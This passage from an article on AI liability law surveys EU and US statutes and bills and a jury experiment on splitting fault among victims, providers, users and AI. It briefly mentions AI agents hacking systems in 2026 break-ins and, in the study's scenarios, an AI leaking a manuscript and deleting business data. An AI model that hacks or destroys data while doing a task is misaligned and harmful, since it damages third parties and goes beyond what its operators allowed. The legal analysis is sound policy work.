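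The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made carelessness easier to prove without making anyone strictly liable. For instance, courts could have presumed a breach of duty if a company refused an order to disclose evidence.

Two American states have passed laws that affect who pays, and neither imposes strict liability. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

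Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 with a law that takes effect in January 2027. According to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), the new law divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame. But this division applies only to discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system influenced. The law could affect how a bank uses AI to approve loans, but not how its agent routes payments.

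### Proposals in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability law for AI systems. Drug & Device Law (2025) lists four routes to liability under the bill: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Only the last is strict, and like the EU directive, it requires a defect. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties could sue, and states could keep or pass stronger protections.

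Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that deployers might be liable if they misused an AI system or modified it without authorization, but could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. This rule would protect victims when the developer can't pay. It would do less to make a bank limit its agent's permissions, because the bank could often hope to have the claim dismissed if its developer could pay.

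Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, released as a draft in October 2026, is stricter. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced another proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, at about the same time. It responds to the break-ins of summer 2026 and would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The developer's test is close to negligence, while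 the operator's is much closer to intent. An operator that never considered the risk could therefore escape liability, which is the gap that worried Weil.

The bill's status is unclear. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the senators had introduced it, but a day later LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reported only that they planned to. At the Senate hearing LaCasse covered, the law professor Paul Ohm made one of the few proposals that include deployers, suggesting that both they and developers be strictly liable for deaths and serious injuries linked to AI cyberattacks.

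None of these federal proposals is law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers strictly liable. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and developers could not defend themselves by saying that they had taken every reasonable precaution or that the model had acted unexpectedly. The bill exempts independent deployers, though they would remain liable under other laws. It covers only the most advanced models and only catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1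 billion in property damage within a year, or major disruption of critical infrastructure. If a developer has released a model's weights, which let anyone run or modify it, the bill covers only reasonably foreseeable harm within five years.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who pays | For what | Is it strict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026 | Mainly manufacturers, including software developers | Injury, and damage to private property or data | Yes, but only for defects |
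| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Whoever was at fault | Harm covered by national fault rules | No |
| California's AB 316 | In force | Whoever is liable under other law | Any harm from AI | No. It only removes a defense |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Takes effect in January 2027 | Developers and deployers, by relative fault | Discrimination | No |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill | Mainly developers | Harm from AI systems | Only one of its four claims, for defects |
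| CLAIM Act | Draft | Developers | Harm to third parties | Yes |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October 2026 | Developers and operators | Hacking | No |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Model bill | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophes | Yes |
| US sanctions law | In force | Whoever makes the forbidden transaction | Violations, even if nobody suffers a loss | Yes |

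Sanctions law is the only one of these that makes an ordinary deployer strictly liable without proof of a defect. Liability also doesn't depend on where the error came from, so Bank of America had to pay for its vendors' mistakes. This rule suits sanctions because the bank sees the transaction, keeps the records and can block the route.

The AI proposals respond to different dangers. In the break-ins that led to the Hawley-Murphy bill, the developers were also the deployers, so those cases give lawmakers little reason to choose between the two roles. If lawmakers make only developers strictly liable, deployers will still be liable for negligence, but that gives them little reason to limit an agent's permissions or workload, because courts find those choices hard to judge.

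### How jurors divide the blame

A rule like Colorado's requires somebody to decide how much each party was at fault. In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues published an experiment on how ordinary people assign fault. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors, and each judged two of four accidents involving AI. The four were a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data.

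The participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that provided the AI system, the person who used it and the AI itself. The study's term for the provider is "deployer", but in the payment example the provider is closer to the developer, and the bank, which gives the agent its task, is closer to the user. About 36% of the participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of their two cases. They did so most often for the leaked manuscript and the deleted data, which the researchers had written so that the provider helped cause the harm.

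The researchers then told the participants that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. Three participants who had given identical first answers about the leaked manuscript reacted quite differently.

| | Victim | Provider | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
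| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved all of the AI's fault to the provider. Participant B increased everyone's share proportionally. Participant C blamed the provider less than before and the victim much more. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced the damages by the victim's share of the fault, Participant C's change would have cost the victim $15,000.

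In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), at least some of its fault moved to the user or the victim. The figure falls to 27% if proportional increases like participant B's don't count. Which figure matters more depends on whether the provider should absorb all of the AI's fault. It probably should if the user only asked a reasonable question. But if the user is a bank that told its agent to cut costs and gave it access to every account, the bank deserves some of that fault.

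No comparison group in the experiment divided the blame twice with the AI on the list both times, so some of the changes may just be inconsistency. Participants also read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and argue with each other. The results are still a warning that a victim's compensation may depend on how jurors reassign the AI's share of the blame, since the AI can't pay.

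In the last stage, the researchers explained how the law uses fault to decide payment, and a calculator showed participants what each party would pay. Some participants learned about rules with a sharp threshold, such as one under which a victim who is at least 50% at fault gets nothing. The researchers tested whether people would change their findings to get the victim paid. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned only about rules without a threshold. One participant reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%. Those who crossed the threshold usually gave a new reason based on the facts, or no reason, and never mentioned the money.

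Nguyen and colleagues conclude that states could safely make careless providers and users of AI "jointly and severally" liable, which lets the victim collect the full compensation from whichever one can pay. This would help if a jury put most of the blame on a user who couldn't pay. It wouldn't help if the jury put most of the blame on the victim, and the victim would still have to prove that somebody was careless.

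OFAC can penalize the bank for the whole violation, so it doesn't have to divide the blame. If the bank tried to recover some of the penalty from the developer, a court might still have to decide how much the model contributed to the violation.
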